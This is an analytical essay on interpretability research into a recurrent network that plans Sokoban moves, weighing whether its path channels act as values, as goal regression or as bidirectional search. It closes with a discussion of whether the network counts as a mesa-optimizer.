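Goal regression accounts for this more easily. When a planner working backward reaches a subgoal that no action achieves, it can return to the last junction and try something else. The network's behavior also somewhat resembles dead-end filling. The main difference is that the network erases only branches that a route has grown into, while dead-end filling starts from all dead ends in the maze.

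The experiment with the positive wall shows that a negative signal spreading from the wall removes the branch. This counts against a version of the value reading that adds a second field spreading from the box, so that only squares on a good route from box to target get a high total. Such a network could also reject the branch, but it would do so without the negative signal.

### The thirteen-square route

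When two routes leave the same box, the channels for their first moves suppress each other on the box's square until one remains. If the activations are values, the remaining channel should belong to the better route. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this in a level with two routes from the box to the target, of lengths 13 and 7. They wrote all but the last two squares of each route into the network's starting state and let the network finish both routes.

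In the first case, both routes reached the target, and the network kept the longer one because it finished in a straight line, which gave it a higher activation when it arrived. In the second case, the long route lacked three squares and the short one still lacked two, and the network kept the short one because it arrived first.

The rewards used in training clearly favour the short route. Suppose this is the last box, so that pushing it onto the target earns 11 points, and every square takes one move. With a penalty of 0.1 per move and a discount of 0.97, the short route is worth about 8.5 and the long one about 6.5. The real difference depends on how far the agent has to walk to get around the corners. An accurate action-value field would not treat these routes as nearly equal, let alone prefer the longer one because of its straight finish.

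The experiment also shows that the outcome depends on the network's starting state. Value iteration reaches the same final values from any starting values, so it would have corrected the planted ones and chosen the short route. Removing a single square from one planted route changed the network's choice. Once the network has settled on a route, the suppression of the other directions makes it hard for a better route to return.

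In ordinary play, the agent still usually takes the short route, because that route connects first. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the path channels don't encode length and that the preference for short routes comes from how the kernels extend paths. This is a strong conclusion to draw from one handmade level, although the two versions of the experiment separate length from time to completion well.

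### Does fading count as discounting?

Another finding might suggest that the network discounts after all, since discounted values become smaller with distance. On a 40×40 level, which the network failed, the activation in the path channels also weakened as the route grew, and the plan faded out after 10 to 15 squares.

Taufeeque and colleagues instead explain that the network trained only on small levels and never needed stronger weights. When they multiplied the weights that update and maintain the hidden state by 1.2, the plans went farther and the network solved the level. The same change let it solve zigzag levels up to 25×25, whereas the original network had failed on any larger than 15×15. With a factor of 1.4 on the 40×40 level, the plan got stuck in a loop and the activations on other squares changed chaotically.

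These results are only weak evidence that the signal is a value. Value iteration would also reach further with a larger discount factor and fail to settle with a factor above 1, but almost any signal that passes repeatedly through the same weights fades if the weights are too small and grows uncontrollably if they are too large.

The fading is compatible with the 13-square route if only unfinished segments fade. The end of a growing segment has support from only one side, so its activation may weaken with each step. Once the segments from the box and the target meet, each square has support from both sides, and the activation could rise to a similar level on short and long routes. The strength of a finished route would then contain little information about its length, even though very long routes never get finished. The experiments do not establish this explanation.

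One could test this by building levels with a single route of 4, 8 or 12 squares and the same number of turns, then measuring the activation on the box's square once the plan stops changing. If the fading comes from discounting, the activation should decline steadily as routes get longer. With the discount factor of 0.97 used in training, it should be about 22% lower for 12 squares than for 4, if activation is proportional to discounted value. If the activation is the same for all three lengths and drops only when routes become too long to complete, the fading is just a limit on range.

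The network does have an output that estimates future reward, which training uses to judge how well the agent is doing. Taufeeque and colleagues think this output probably works by counting the active squares in the path channels. This would be a simple method, since more planned moves mean more penalties and a later reward. If so, the network computes the value from the finished plan, whereas value iteration computes the values first and derives the route from them.

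### How much of the activity is value?

The title of the first version mentions a "value function", which the later title replaces with path channels and kernels. The comparison with values makes sense because the network selects the direction with the larger number, and what happens at one end of a route can change a choice at the other. Other channels can also make a route more or less likely by adding to or subtracting from its activation.

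Taufeeque and colleagues also list differences between the network and a classical search, which assigns a value to a plan and stores it. In the network, a plan's effective value emerges from activations that raise and lower each other along the route until they settle. This may help explain why a probe that Taufeeque and colleagues trained in 2024 to find the value of each plan failed. A probe for a single number could easily fail if the network compares directions on individual squares.

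The activations work as strengths of preference, so it is reasonable to call them values in that loose sense. But they don't behave like the output of Bellman backups. A backup would rank the two planted routes by their rewards and leave the squares near a target unchanged when a branch farther out was blocked.

Squares off the chosen route provide limited evidence. A complete action-value field would have useful values at every square from which a box can reach a target. The network instead suppresses rival routes once it has found one for a box, which fits a selective planner. But the informal list of channels includes one in the second layer that seems to mark all possible paths to targets, and another that seems to contain alternative paths. If the network has a wider field, these channels would be a sensible place to look for it. One could move a box while leaving the walls and targets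 unchanged, and check whether the activity on distant squares stays the same.

### How much of it is goal regression?

For a single box, the backward half of the process is close to goal regression. It starts at the target, adds pushes in reverse order, and abandons a branch that can't continue. Goal regression has no forward half, so "bidirectional search" describes the whole process better. That term is still imperfect, because a classical bidirectional search tracks complete states, while the network keeps pieces of routes.

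The difference matters when there are several boxes. According to Taufeeque and colleagues, the network considers each box separately and has no unified representation of the state. A regression planner would keep the requirements for all the boxes in one subgoal. Nobody has found such a subgoal in the network, which has separate routes for the boxes.

The network must handle many interactions between boxes, since it solves almost all ordinary levels with four boxes. The long-term channels deal with some of them by holding back one box's move until another box has passed. The network may also have learned shortcuts for common conflicts. Taufeeque and colleagues can't yet explain how it decides when to switch back and forth between boxes, which the agent sometimes does to save moves. They also found that moving the agent by one square, or slightly changing an obstacle's shape, could change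 which plan the network chose for no apparent reason.

A better test of regression would use pairs of levels that are identical when each box is considered alone but require different orders when both boxes are present. One could then check whether the order appears in the long-term channels before the first push. If it does, the network represents at least part of the joint condition. If the order appears only after one box has moved, the network more likely plans for each box separately and repairs conflicts as they arise.

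The evidence from the weights comes mainly from one trained network. In the first version of their paper, Taufeeque and colleagues say they are fairly confident that other networks with the same architecture learn the same method on Sokoban, but that they can't prove it. Bush and colleagues saw plans grow from both ends in their separately trained DRC, which gives this claim some support. They also report evidence of planning in a network without recurrence and in a DRC that plays a small version of Pac-Man, but this doesn't show that those networks have the same kernels.

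### Is the network a mesa-optimizer?

Taufeeque and colleagues go further and claim that their network is a mesa-optimizer, a term Hubinger and colleagues introduced in 2019 for a learned system that itself optimises for a goal. The worry is that training might reward a system for one thing while the system learns to pursue another. Without a clear example, it is hard to study how such a goal is stored or how to correct it. Taufeeque and colleagues say they have found one, citing the network's planning process and learned value function.

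They think the learned value function already differs from the training reward, because training penalised every move but the path channels don't account for route length. They describe the difference as benign. It hardly shows in normal levels, and the network preferred the longer route only when given a planted starting state.

Part of the claim holds whether the activations are values or planned moves. The network constructs routes toward targets, drops routes that fail, and uses the result to act. Intervening on the routes changes what the agent does. If that is enough for optimisation, the network is optimising in both cases.

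The claim that the network learned a value function depends more on how one interprets activation strength. If activation strength counts as value, the network has an objective that one can compare with the training reward, and the two differ because the network's objective has no penalty for route length. If the strengths merely help one route suppress another, the goal is in the weights that start routes at targets, and the preference for whichever route connects first is a side effect of the search. In that case, the network looks for a route that works without ranking routes by quality.

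In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues defined search as generating several possible plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the one with the highest value. They concluded with low confidence that the network does not do this, since they had found no plans that were active simultaneously and no way of comparing them. The later work found both. Two routes can be active at once, and the stronger one suppresses the other. Blocked routes also lose activation, which is a simple evaluation of their outcomes.

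Whether the network meets the last condition still depends on what counts as "highest value". It selects the route with the strongest activation, which in the planted level was the longer route and the worse one under the training reward. This could be accurate optimisation of a slightly different goal or crude optimisation of the intended one. Telling these apart requires knowing whether fast connection is itself part of the network's goal. One test is to add enough ticks before the first move for both routes to connect and for the shorter to replace the longer. If the network still keeps the longer route whenever that one connects first, its search has no mechanism for improving a solution that already works.
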